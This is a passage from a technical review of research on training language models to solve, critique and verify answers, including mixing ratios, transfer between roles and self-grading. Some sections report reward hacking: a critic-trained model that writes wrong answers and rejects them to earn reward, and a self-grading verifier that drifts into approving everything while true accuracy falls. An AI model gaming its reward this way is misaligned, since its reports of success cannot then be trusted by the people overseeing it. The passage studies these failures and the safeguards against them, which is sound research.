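Early in the joint training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only about 10% of its answers were right. If the critic judges all of them, its accuracy on wrong answers ($P_2$) counts nine times as much as its accuracy on right ones ($P_1$), so it gets more reward by rejecting answers it is unsure about. Training the critic on equal numbers of right and wrong answers removes this incentive. Without that balance, judging accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.9% and solving accuracy from 59.3% to 57.3%, so a critic biased toward rejection may also make the model slightly worse at solving problems.

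Yang and colleagues could also adjust the critic's strictness by changing its rewards. A reward of 0.8 for a correct rejection and 0.6 for a correct acceptance made it harsher, and swapping the two values made it more lenient. They measured this effect only on the critic's verdicts, so it isn't known whether a harsher critic also became a more hesitant solver.

Yang and colleagues saw the clearest harm when they trained a model only as a critic, on answers it was writing at the time. The model began to give wrong answers and reject them all, which earned the reward for correct verdicts. The researchers describe the wrong answers as deliberate, but only the critiques were rewarded, so nothing directly taught the model to answer wrongly. Drift through the shared weights could have the same result. As the model got worse at solving problems, always saying "wrong" earned more reward, and learning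 to say it may have made its solving worse still. This explanation is weaker if the run had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because constant rejection would then earn only half the available reward, but the run may not have been balanced. When the model was also rewarded for its solutions, fresh answers worked better than ones sampled in advance.

### A critic of answers about images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) give better evidence, in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, that critic training does more than teach a format. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, on 40,000 comparisons. Each comparison had an image, a question and two answers, and the model had to choose the better answer or declare a tie. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on matching the preference of a human or a GPT model, and one-tenth on reasoning first and putting the verdict in a box.

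Critic training raised the average score across 22 problem-solving tests from 53.7 to 56.4. Solver training on 70,000 problems raised the same base model to 56.7, so critic training did almost as well. When the team rewarded only the format and ignored the verdict in a control run, the model averaged 54.0, so format explains about 0.3 of the 2.7-point gain. Most of the rest seems to come from perceiving images more accurately. On general perception tests, format training left the average at 57.4, while critic training raised it to 60.7.

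Solving and judging improved together for about 200 steps, but solving peaked near step 350 and then declined. Testing only after a long run could understate how much critic training helps.

Imitating critiques worked well in mathematics but not here. When Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GPT's written critiques of 40,000 comparisons, it scored 0.3 to 1.4 points lower than the untrained model in all four categories of solving. One possible reason is that the mathematics models were base models with no instruction tuning, so they had more to learn from a teacher's text. Another is that the critiques in this study compared answers against five set criteria, which may require less reasoning than finding an error in a calculation.

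### How much critic training to mix in

In programming, including a small share of critic exercises in training worked better than including none, but training only on critic exercises did not help overall. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 23,000 programming problems. In their mixed runs, they turned 20% of the problems into critic exercises by adding to each a program written by another Qwen model. They labelled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests.

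On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.2%, the solver-only model 56.6% and the mixed model 59.0%. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 57.5%, 59.6% and 60.8%. The team also used LiveCodeBench to choose which checkpoint to report, which inflates these scores, but the mixed models also had higher averages than the solver-only models across all the coding benchmarks. On four sets of logic puzzles, which neither training set contained, the mixed 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% and the solver-only model 48.8%.

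The team then varied the share of critic exercises while keeping the total number of examples fixed. These are the scores of the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Share of critic exercises | EvalPlus | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | Aider-Polyglot | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.2 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| 0% | 84.9 | 40.6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 45.7 |
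| 20% | 86.5 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| 50% | 86.5 | 42.4 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 85.2 | 41.6 | 17.6 | 21.3 | 56.6 | 44.5 |

Training only as a critic barely changed the average score. It helped on LiveCodeBench as much as solver-only training did, but the score on BigCodeBench-Hard fell by 3.3 points, or five of its 148 tasks. Ruan and colleagues attribute the poor result to a change in disposition, writing that a model trained only on critiques tends to judge and analyse candidate solutions when it should be producing one. This is the clearest case so far of critic training changing how a model behaves as a solver, but the evidence is their description and the scores. Counting the responses that discuss a solution without giving a complete program would show how much of the loss comes from this habit and how much from weaker programming.

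They did find that the model trained on 20% critic exercises reasoned at greater length than the solver-only model and put many more explanatory comments in its code. Longer reasoning may account for part of its higher accuracy, since making it reason even longer raised its LiveCodeBench score from 59.0% to 62.0%. A fair comparison would let the solver-only model reason for as long. But critic training doesn't always lengthen reasoning. Chen and colleagues' verifier-trained model wrote much shorter answers than their solver-trained one.

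The benefit of mixing varies across the four studies. The table gives the average solving accuracy of one model from each study, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Subject and method of critic training | Before | Critic only | Solver only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, imitation (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | 37.8 | 57.1 | 49.7 | 54.8 |
| Mathematics, reward (Qwen2.5-7B) | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
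| Code, reward (Qwen3-4B, 20% critic) | 44.8 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 47.2 |
| Images, reward (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 53.7 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 55.5 |

In the imitation study, the solutions were the weaker training material, so adding them to the critiques may only have diluted the better data. The image result looks more like interference, since each kind of training worked well alone and the mixture did worse than either. However, Wang, Li and colleagues tried only one ratio, 40,000 critic examples to 70,000 solver examples. A different ratio might have done better, because the ratio mattered a lot in code.

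The order of training also mattered. In the image study, solver training followed by critic training gave the best solving score, 57.5, while the reverse order gave 56.5. In the imitation study, adding a separate stage of training on solutions after the critiques lowered the average to 51.6%, compared with 54.8% when the two were mixed.

### Weaker first answers and needless revisions

A model that learns to correct its answers may get fewer of them right the first time. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, trained one network to solve a problem, critique its solution and write a correction. Their method, SCOP, rewards correct solutions and successful corrections. It rewards a critique based on how many of the resulting corrections succeed, and penalizes it for faulting a correct solution or missing the error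 in a wrong one.

With Qwen2.5-7B, SCOP had the least accurate first answers of the five methods compared (71.3% right) but the most accurate final answers (76.6%). Revision corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of the problems and made right answers wrong on 6.4%, or about one in eleven of the right first answers. The pattern was weaker with DeepSeek-Math-7B, where SCOP had the second-best first answers and made the fewest right answers wrong (3.0%).

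The reward may explain the weaker first answers better than interference does. Bao and colleagues set the bonus so that a right correction earned twice as much as a right first answer. The solver could therefore rely on a later correction, much as an actor could rely on an editor in the planning experiments.

Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on complete sequences of solution, critique and correction. For right solutions, the model imitated all three parts. For wrong solutions, it imitated only the critique and correction, and a weight $\lambda$ set how much these examples counted. Final accuracy was best with $\lambda$ between about 0.9 and 1.1. The model learned too little about solving when the weight was larger, and too little about correcting when it was smaller. After imitation alone, the model's revisions did more harm than good. Qwen2.5-7B fixed 4.4% of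 answers and spoiled 5.7%.

*ReCrit* (2026) also found that a model with better first answers can give worse answers after criticism. On ChemBench, a chemistry test, a model trained with ordinary GRPO got 56.0% of first answers right, but only 54.5% after receiving criticism. With ReCrit's own method, which trains the model on how its answers change under criticism, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 61.0%.

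A model that solves problems well may still judge its own solutions badly. Wang, Yue and Chen had their critique-trained model check its own solutions and try again if it found an error. On MATH, this lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 74.6% when the check was a separate step, and to 73.5% when the model solved and checked in one response. In one case the model correctly worked out that four bowls and four glasses can make 16 pairs, then rejected its solution because of a rule that wasn't in the question. The prompts in these tests asked for a check, and the studies don't report how often critic-trained models second-guess right answers unprompted.

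### Why critic training might improve solving

The simplest explanation is that critic exercises are extra training on the same problems. This may account for some of GC-RL's advantage over solver-only training, because the joint runs did more work per problem. It fits the code experiment poorly, since Ruan and colleagues replaced solver examples instead of adding to them. Wang, Yue and Chen also used equal numbers of critiques and solutions. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds its training set from critiques of different solutions to a single problem, so a gain on other problems can't come from having practised a wider range of them.

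Critic training may instead help because the model sees what separates right answers from wrong ones. This could explain why imitating critiques beat imitating solutions, which contain no marked errors. Wang, Yue and Chen tried three data sources and found that WebInstruct, whose answers were the worst to imitate, produced the most useful critiques. They suggest that the model learned from the mistakes, but WebInstruct also covers more topics than the other two sources. Contrast explains gains over solver-only reinforcement learning less convincingly, because GRPO already contrasts right answers with wrong ones. A direct test would train one critic to write critiques of a mixture of right and wrong answers, and another to write critiques of wrong answers alone.

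The third possibility is that judging an answer often requires solving the problem. Zeng and colleagues' smallest evaluator usually worked out the answer before the generator did, so a critic can practise solving while it judges. Judging and solving also improved together in the image study, which fits this explanation, although one may not have caused the other. Yang's smallest model judged poorly, which counts against this explanation, at least for that model.

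Rewarding a critic for the results of its advice strengthens the overlap between critic training and solver training. When Yang and colleagues added a reward for critiques that led to a successful correction, both solving and judging improved. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), critics advised a separate model with frozen weights and earned reward when that model succeeded. After a few hundred training steps, the critics increasingly wrote out solutions for the other model to follow. If a critic always gives a full solution and the other model copies it, the critic's reward is its own accuracy as a solver, so critic training becomes solver training with a different prompt.

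For critics rewarded only for their verdicts, practice at solving problems seems the most plausible source of the gains that format doesn't explain, but none of these teams tested its effect separately. They could train one critic with access to the reference answer and another without it. The first could judge solutions by comparing final answers, while the second would often have to solve the problem itself. If both became equally good solvers, practice at solving would not be the reason.

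## Whether learning to solve also teaches a model to check

Training a model to solve problems has improved its checking in some experiments and worsened it in others. The results differ partly because the solver training differed and partly because researchers tested checking in different ways. Critic training often makes a model a better solver, and the reverse seems just as plausible, because a model that can work out the right answer can compare it with the one it has to judge.

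### One model trained to answer, judge and critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) offered an early way to compare these skills in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language models on several jobs together, including summarising one aspect of a text, saying whether a summary had flaws, and writing a critique of it. They also made four synthetic tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program could check both answers and critiques. Because they trained the same weights on every job, they expected any information about a mistake that was available to the model when solving to be available when critiquing too.

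They measured every skill by the quality of the answers it led to. The solver's score is the average quality of a single answer. For the verifier's score, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it judges less likely to be flawed. For the critic's score, the model critiques both answers, a human or a program rates how serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique is kept. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time. Choosing between two answers at random would give 60%, and choosing perfectly would give 84%, since both answers are wrong only 16% of the time. A verifier that reaches 72% has achieved half the possible gain.

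Choosing among several answers by verdict or by critique worked better than taking a single answer, except on tasks that the models couldn't do at all. Verdicts worked better than critiques for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, so the models could apparently detect flaws that they didn't put into words. The gap on summaries persisted in larger models. Critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension.

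These gaps compare skills within a jointly trained model, so without a model trained only to answer, they can't show whether learning one job improved another. The models also learned only by imitation, and Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether reinforcement learning would change the results. Later studies have trained the roles separately and with reinforcement learning, and others have followed the skills as they develop. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models learn to verify a fact before they can produce it, and that further training damages verification less than production. After an update, a model could accept both the old answer and the new one as correct.

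### Solver-only and verifier-only training

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training some Qwen2.5 models only as solvers and others only as verifiers. The table shows accuracy in percent at all three model sizes. Judging accuracy is measured on another model's solutions, and solving accuracy is averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Judging, untrained | Judging, solver only | Judging, verifier only | Solving, solver only | Solving, verifier only |
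|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

From the smallest model to the largest, solver training changed judging accuracy by +0.37, −4.63 and +4.38 points, while verifier training raised it by 16.73, 5.87 and 5.04 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't bring a matching improvement in checking. That fits the results for the two smaller models, but for the 7B model, solver training raised accuracy 87% as much as verifier training did. Their plot of checking ability over the course of training covers only the 1.5B model.

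The 1.5B model's large gain from verifier training may also overstate how much better it became at checking. Its accuracy before this training was 45.6%, about what guessing would give if right and wrong solutions were equally common. A strong lean towards one verdict could also produce that accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy on right and wrong solutions separately, so some of the gain could come from a change in how readily the model accepts an answer.

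In the other direction, models trained to verify matched models trained to solve at solving problems, although verifier training never rewarded them for a solution. The 7B verifier-trained model did most clearly worse on AIME 2025, where it scored 11.7% and the solver-trained model scored 18.1%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems but counts as much towards the six-benchmark average as MATH500. On the other five benchmarks, the verifier-trained model averaged 43.8% and the solver-trained model 43.1%.

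The main results leave out the untrained models' solving scores, so they don't show how much solver training improved solving. If it achieved little, then verifier training matching it means little. For the 1.5B model, a plot shows solving improving during verifier training. Average majority-vote scores on four benchmarks, a rough measure of the gain, were 23.1% for the untrained model, 23.4% for the solver-trained model and 25.1% for the verifier-trained model. Solver training barely improved solving by this measure, so it isn't surprising that it didn't improve checking.

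At 7B, a comparison with another team's baseline suggests that both kinds of training helped with hard problems and that neither did much for easier ones. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same untrained model scored 74.0% on MATH500. Chen's solver-trained model scored 70.9% and the verifier-trained one 74.7%. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 together, the untrained model scored 6.7%, while the solver-trained model averaged 17.2% and the verifier-trained one 15.6%. These comparisons are rough because the teams used different prompts and sampling.

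Another test shows that the verifier's skill carried over into solving. Chen and colleagues took the untrained 7B model's solutions to 1,545 problems and had GPT-4.1 rewrite their opening steps to include mistakes. Each model then had to continue from the faulty opening. The verifier-trained model recovered much more often than the untrained one. Solver training helped only slightly. The verifier-trained model also wrote shorter answers, and Chen and colleagues think this is because it catches errors early.

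### Mixing the roles or alternating between them

Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of training one model in both roles. The first trains on both objectives at every step. The second trains the model as a verifier for 400 steps and then as a solver for 600. The third inserts a phase of verifier training after every few solver steps. The table shows average solving accuracy in percent.

| Schedule | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
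|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Verifier first, then solver | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Mixing harmed only the 7B model, and most of the drop was on AIME 2025, where its score fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. Without that test, mixing averaged 42.7% and solver-only training 43.1%. Alternating still had the highest average, at 44.8%.

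It is tempting to blame gradient conflict, but alternating doesn't remove a conflict. Let $g_S$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the solver's and verifier's losses. A plain gradient step for the solver followed by one for the verifier moves the weights to approximately

$$\theta - \eta g_S - \eta g_V + \eta^2 H_V g_S,$$

where $H_V$ holds the second derivatives of the verifier's loss. A single step on both losses moves them to $\theta - \eta g_S - \eta g_V$. The two results differ only in the last term, which is small when the learning rate $\eta$ is small. If the gradients point in opposed directions, both schedules suffer from it almost equally. The curvature term could matter more over long phases, but there are simpler differences between the schedules.

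Alternation gives each role its own training steps, so neither role can dominate the other's steps as the aggregator did in the voting workflow. Chen and colleagues also used the same training settings for every schedule, and those settings may suit some schedules better than others.

Other teams' results also favour tuning as the explanation. GC-RL mixed critic and solver training and improved solving in all five models. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained both roles in every step at the same three model sizes as Chen and colleagues, and its models solved more problems than solver-only models at every size. It used PPO and added only 128 checking exercises to each batch of 1,024 problems. In *V₁* (2026), a model trained both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs wrote better programs than one trained only to write them. None of these results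 rules out a conflict between the roles in Chen's 7B run. Measuring the gradients from the two roles during that run and varying the share of checking exercises would test for one.

Liu and colleagues also found that, at 1.5B parameters, a solver-only model judged its own answers correctly 26.8% of the time and a jointly trained model 74.5%. This could mean that solver training teaches almost no checking, but the 47.7-point gap can't all count as skill at finding errors. The verifier had to give one of three scores: 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer without a box around it. Guessing at random would be correct a third of the time, so the solver-only model may simply not have learned to use the scale. On hard benchmarks, where most of a small model's answers are wrong, a model could also score well by always giving −0.5.

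### Stronger reasoners that judge better

DeepCritic provides evidence that skill at solving can carry over to checking. Yang and colleagues gave existing models step-by-step mathematics solutions and asked them to find the first wrong step or say there was none. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on wrong solutions and its accuracy on right ones, which is low if either accuracy is low.

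Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.1%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to imitate the long written reasoning of a stronger model, scored 63.4%. The corresponding Llama models with 8 billion parameters differed even more, scoring 21.0% and 60.5%. Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a critic, first on 4,500 written critiques and then with reinforcement learning on automatically labelled solutions. The resulting critic scored 63.5%, about the same as the distilled Qwen model, which had no critic training.

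Specialising in mathematics didn't have the same effect. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 20.0%, well below the general model of the same size. At 72 billion parameters, the mathematics model scored 47.9% and the general one 54.6%. The mathematics models may have been too lenient. A critic that accepts 95% of right solutions but finds the error in only 11% of wrong ones would score about 20%.

Scale helps but can't explain these results, since the distilled 7B model outscored the general 72B one. The content of the solver training is a better explanation. In *When Does Verification Pay Off*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched the solutions of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found them in 73% of outputs from the DeepSeek-R1 family and 96% of those from Qwen3, but in only 1–2% of those from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. A model that learns to solve by writing out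 its doubts and checks gets much more practice at verification than one that learns from solutions without checks.

This still compares finished models, which differ in much more than their solver training. Researchers could isolate the effect by training two copies of one model on equally accurate solutions, with the checks removed from one set, and then testing both copies as verifiers.

### How the test affects the result

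*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) avoids most of these differences by training copies of one model in several ways. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then trained a separate copy for 400 steps with reinforcement learning in each of five subjects: mathematics, code, science, following instructions and using tools over several turns. Another copy trained on all five subjects for 1,000 steps. Training rewarded the models only for doing the tasks, not for judging answers. Each model then judged its own answers, seeing either the final answer alone or the full reasoning as well.

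Mathematics training raised the average judging score from 71.8% to 76.8% when the model saw only the final answer, but lowered it from 83.3% to 77.0% when it saw the full reasoning. Whether solver training appears to help or harm checking therefore depends on which test is used. The table compares solving with judging from the full reasoning, in percentages, on AIME 2024, the science test GPQA, and IFEval, which tests following instructions.

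| Reinforcement learning | AIME, solving | AIME, judging | GPQA, solving | GPQA, judging | IFEval, solving | IFEval, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 91.8 | 42.7 | 73.4 | 79.5 | 72.3 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 93.8 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 80.6 | 64.2 |
| Tool use | 57.6 | 95.3 | 46.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 88.5 |
| All five subjects | 81.2 | 86.2 | 53.6 | 42.6 | 93.5 | 27.5 |

After mathematics training, the model judged mathematics answers slightly better, but its average judging score fell, mostly because it judged science answers worse. On GPQA, a science benchmark, it solved 58.5% of the questions and scored 56.2% at judging answers. If the judging score is the share of correct verdicts, the model would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Before this training, its verdicts were much better than always accepting or always rejecting.

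Each model judges its own answers, so its judging score can rise simply because it solves more problems. On AIME, mathematics training raised the score a model would get by accepting every answer from 56.0% to 77.7%. The model's actual score when judging from the final answer rose from 72.9% to 81.2%, so its margin over accepting every answer shrank from about 17 points to less than 4. This weakens the study's finding that better solvers are better at judging final answers.

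Training on tool use gives clearer evidence of positive transfer. It barely changed how often the model solved these problems, but it made the model better at judging solutions from their full reasoning, both on all three benchmarks and in code. The researchers suggest that using tools teaches a model to examine intermediate results before continuing. As with the distilled models, solver training seems to have improved checking when it included practice at checking.

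Training on all five subjects had a much worse effect. The model followed the instructions in 93.5% of the IFEval tasks but gave correct verdicts on only 27.5% of its responses. It must therefore have rejected, or failed to give a usable verdict on, at least about 70% of its correct responses. This suggests a change in disposition or format, since a model that follows instructions this well presumably understands most of them.

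The effect also depends on whose answers the model judges. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after the training that turns a base model into a reasoning assistant. After training, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers but were better at checking answers from other model families. The improvement agrees with the 4.4-point gain in Chen's 7B model, which judged another model's solutions. But this training includes more than practice at solving, so that practice can't explain the whole change.

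### Separate circuits for computing and checking

How a model works internally may help explain why learning to solve problems doesn't automatically make it better at checking answers. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters handled sums of two single-digit numbers. They looked for the circuits for solving and checking, meaning the small set of connections that each task depends on.

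Four models were given short word problems with worked solutions. In one, the solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples. All four models could compute the correct sum every time, but they struggled to spot errors like this one, where the calculation and the conclusion contain the same wrong number. Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with about 60% when the two numbers disagreed.

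The circuits explain the difference. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. In the middle layers, certain attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, compare the digits of the result with those of the final answer. If the digits match, the model tends to accept the solution. The correct sum becomes readable only in later layers, too late for this comparison to use it. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activity from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B into layer 1, accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 points.

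Solver training could therefore strengthen the later layers without improving the check. The mathematics version of the 1.5B model was right 99% of the time when the numbers disagreed, but it too struggled when they agreed. Its success on the easier test also contrasts with the 7B mathematics model's poor DeepCritic score. A model that is good at comparing two digits may not be good at finding a faulty step in an argument, even though both tasks are forms of checking.

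The unequal transfer between solving and checking could come from the practice at solving that a verifier gets when it works out the answer before judging. *S²R* (2025) found that existing models tend to verify by solving the problem again and comparing answers. In the DeepCritic study, the distilled Qwen model often went on to produce the correct answer even when told to stop at the first error. Separate circuits alone can't explain the inequality, because if solving and checking used entirely different weights, training either would leave the other unchanged.

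Writing out a solution also avoids the problem of the late result, because once the model has written "13", its early layers can use that number when it writes its verdict. Reward for a correct verdict can then strengthen the solving that led to it. Solver training has no such effect on checking unless the solutions contain checks. This would explain why verifier training improved solving in Chen's smallest model while solver training left its checking almost unchanged. It remains a hypothesis, because Bertolazzi and colleagues studied immediate verdicts on very simple sums and didn't follow the circuits through training.

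## When a network grades its own answers

Chen and colleagues rewarded their verifiers for matching known answers, so a verifier could increase its reward only by judging more accurately. Many tasks have no known answer, and for these a developer may use the verifier's verdict as the solver's reward. If the solver and verifier share weights, the reward can rise because the answers improve or because the verifier becomes more lenient.

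Suppose half of a solver's answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 60% of all answers. If the solver improves until 60% of its answers are right, acceptance rises to 66%. Acceptance also rises to 66% if the answers stay the same but the verifier starts accepting 42% of the wrong ones.

Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the solver writes answer $y$, and $r_\theta(y)$ the verifier's average score for it. The expected reward is $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r_\theta(y)$, and its gradient has two parts:

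$$\nabla J = \sum_y r_\theta(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla r_\theta(y).$$

Following the first part makes highly scored answers more likely. Following the second raises the scores of answers that the solver already writes. The second part is zero if the verifier is separate or frozen. It also disappears if the developer treats the scores as fixed numbers and trains only on the answers, although those updates can still change the verifier through the weights it shares with the solver.

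### A checklist as the reward

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied self-grading on prompts that contain several requirements. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the verifier answers each question about the solver's response. The basic reward is the share of items that pass. Suppose a user wants a list of exactly three points that mentions Paris and avoids the word "travel". A response that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3. An all-or-nothing verdict would give it 0, the same as a response that met none.

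A checklist also averages out some of the verifier's mistakes. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, while the average of $K$ independent verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. But incomplete responses get partial credit. On IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain requirements that a program can check, checklists gave better results than single verdicts when the verifier was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (84.2% against 80.8%). With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, single verdicts did slightly better (85.6% against 85.0%).

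The solver in these runs was Cohere's Command R7B, which scored 73.89% before reinforcement learning. Training with a separate verifier raised its score by up to 11.1 points in 500 steps. Training with exact checks by a program raised it to 88.92%.

### Approval collapse

But when Command R7B graded its own responses using the same weights that generated them, its IFEval accuracy without safeguards fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the verifier comes to approve nearly every item, whether or not the response satisfies it.

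They give two causes. One is that the verifier starts with the same biases as the solver, so it may be most overconfident about the responses the solver produces most easily. The other is the second part of the gradient above. Greater leniency raises the reward just as better responses do, and nothing in the training favours better responses over leniency.

Another of their runs suggests that the second cause matters more. When a frozen copy of the starting model graded the responses, the solver scored 73.83% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. The frozen copy had the same biases but couldn't become more lenient. This run was only half as long, though, so a slower decline might have come later.

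A verifier that approves every response can't by itself explain the 19-point fall. Under GRPO, equal rewards give every response an advantage of zero, so the solver would stop learning rather than get worse. Most of the damage probably came earlier, when the verifier was lenient but still rewarded some responses more than others. Updates to the verifier could also have harmed the solver, because the two share weights.

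Zhang and colleagues argued that sharing weights gives a network fewer ways to exploit a reward, because most changes that help one role would disturb the others. But their proof covers only changes to the shared weights that leave the Judge and Editor unaffected, so it doesn't apply to a network that raises its reward by changing the Judge.

### Keeping the verifier strict

Dash and colleagues tried four safeguards. The simplest is to ask the verifier about each item several times and use the share of "yes" answers, which reduces noise in the reward.

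They also trained the verifier on examples that each contain a prompt, a response, a checklist item and the correct verdict. These known verdicts give the verifier a standard that doesn't depend on what the solver currently writes.

A third safeguard, replay, adds the solver's recent responses to the verifier's training and uses the verifier's own votes as labels. A response becomes a "yes" example if at least 75% of the votes approve it and a "no" example if at most 37.5% do. With eight votes, six or more approvals make a "yes" example, three or fewer make a "no" example, and responses with four or five are left out. Requiring a larger majority for "yes" than for "no" makes it harder for doubtful approvals to become training labels.

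The last safeguard penalizes "yes" votes for responses that failed at least one requirement. This directly counters growing leniency, but it can also penalize correct votes. If a response meets two of three requirements, the penalty lowers the verifier's approval of the two it met. This may be why a smaller penalty worked better.

| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.89 |
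| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.83 |
| Shared weights, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| Shared, labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.77 |
| Shared, labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 100 | 75.56 |
| Shared, labelled examples and replay, 3 votes | 100 | 76.27 |
| Shared, labelled examples and replay, 8 votes | 100 | 77.02 |
| Separate, GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.41 |
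| Separate, GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.00 |

The best self-graded run gained about 3 points, much less than the runs with stronger separate verifiers. The runs with safeguards also lasted only 100 steps, so we can't tell whether the safeguards would still prevent a collapse at step 400. Part of their gain may come from training the verifier on true labels, which can improve the solver even without self-grading.

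### Updating the verifier or freezing it

Freezing the verifier prevents it from becoming lenient, but also stops it from learning. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026) measured this drawback in a model that checks whether captions match images. One network plays three roles. The Mutator changes a detail in a correct caption, for example turning four divers into five. The Verifier gives a verdict and an explanation, the Repairer tries to correct the caption, and the Verifier judges the result.

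The table shows the average scores of Qwen3.5-2B on four sets of caption-matching tests and on three broader tests of image understanding.

| Arrangement | Caption matching | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.22 | 58.77 |
| Frozen copy of the model as Verifier | 85.12 | 59.81 |
| Frozen outside model as Verifier | 86.07 | 60.54 |
| Separate adapter for each role | 86.41 | 60.78 |
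| All roles share all weights | 86.85 | 61.03 |

Freezing the model's own Verifier lowered the two averages by 1.73 and 1.22 points compared with full sharing. Over three runs, the caption-matching average with full sharing had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the loss from freezing is probably real. Full sharing's 0.44-point lead over separate adapters is less certain.

Training raised the caption-matching average by 1.9 points even when the Verifier was frozen. The frozen copy would still score 83.22, so the tests must have used the trained weights. Practice at altering and repairing captions therefore seems to have made the network better at checking them, which is positive transfer between roles.

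Surprisingly, this network didn't collapse. The Mutator earns 1 if the Verifier accepts its altered caption and 0.5 if the Verifier rejects the repaired one. The Repairer earns 0.8 if the Verifier accepts its repair and 0.7 if the verdict changes. Ignoring the small penalties for long edits, the two roles would earn a total of 1.8 per caption if the Verifier approved everything, but only 1.5 if its verdicts were correct and the repair succeeded. One likely reason the network didn't collapse is that Huang and colleagues assign these rewards to altering and repairing, so the Verifier isn't directly rewarded for approving captions. They also penalised the network for moving away from its starting behaviour, which Dash and colleagues didn't do.

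In an audit using labels from outside the training, the Verifier's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 83.6%. The network's own approval rate was a less reliable measure of improvement. It rose from 46.3% to 56.6% between steps 450 and 600, while the average on the broader tests fell slightly. Accuracy also fell by about 2 points on ViVerBench, a visual verification benchmark from other researchers, so the improvement in checking captions didn't extend to every kind of checking.

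Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tested freezing without any outside labels. They built on test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on unlabelled problems by treating its most common answer as correct. That answer may be wrong, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding it drives the model to give its most likely answer every time, whether or not it is true. On AIME 2025, test-time reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 7.8% to 3.3%.

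Li, Shan and colleagues therefore let the verifier choose the label when few of the solver's samples agree. If at least 60% of the samples agree, the majority answer trains both roles. If between 40% and 60% agree, it trains only the solver. If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks each of the five most common answers eight times. Among the answers that pass more than half of their checks, the most common becomes the label. If none do, the model skips the problem.

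The 4-billion-parameter model scored 18.2% on AIME 2025 when it was trained as both solver and verifier. Freezing the verifier reduced that score to 9.8% and also lowered the results on the other four benchmarks tested. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the solver changed, while the updated verifier's error rate fell. A verifier that stays the same can become less accurate because the answers it judges are changing.

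### Earlier self-rewarding models

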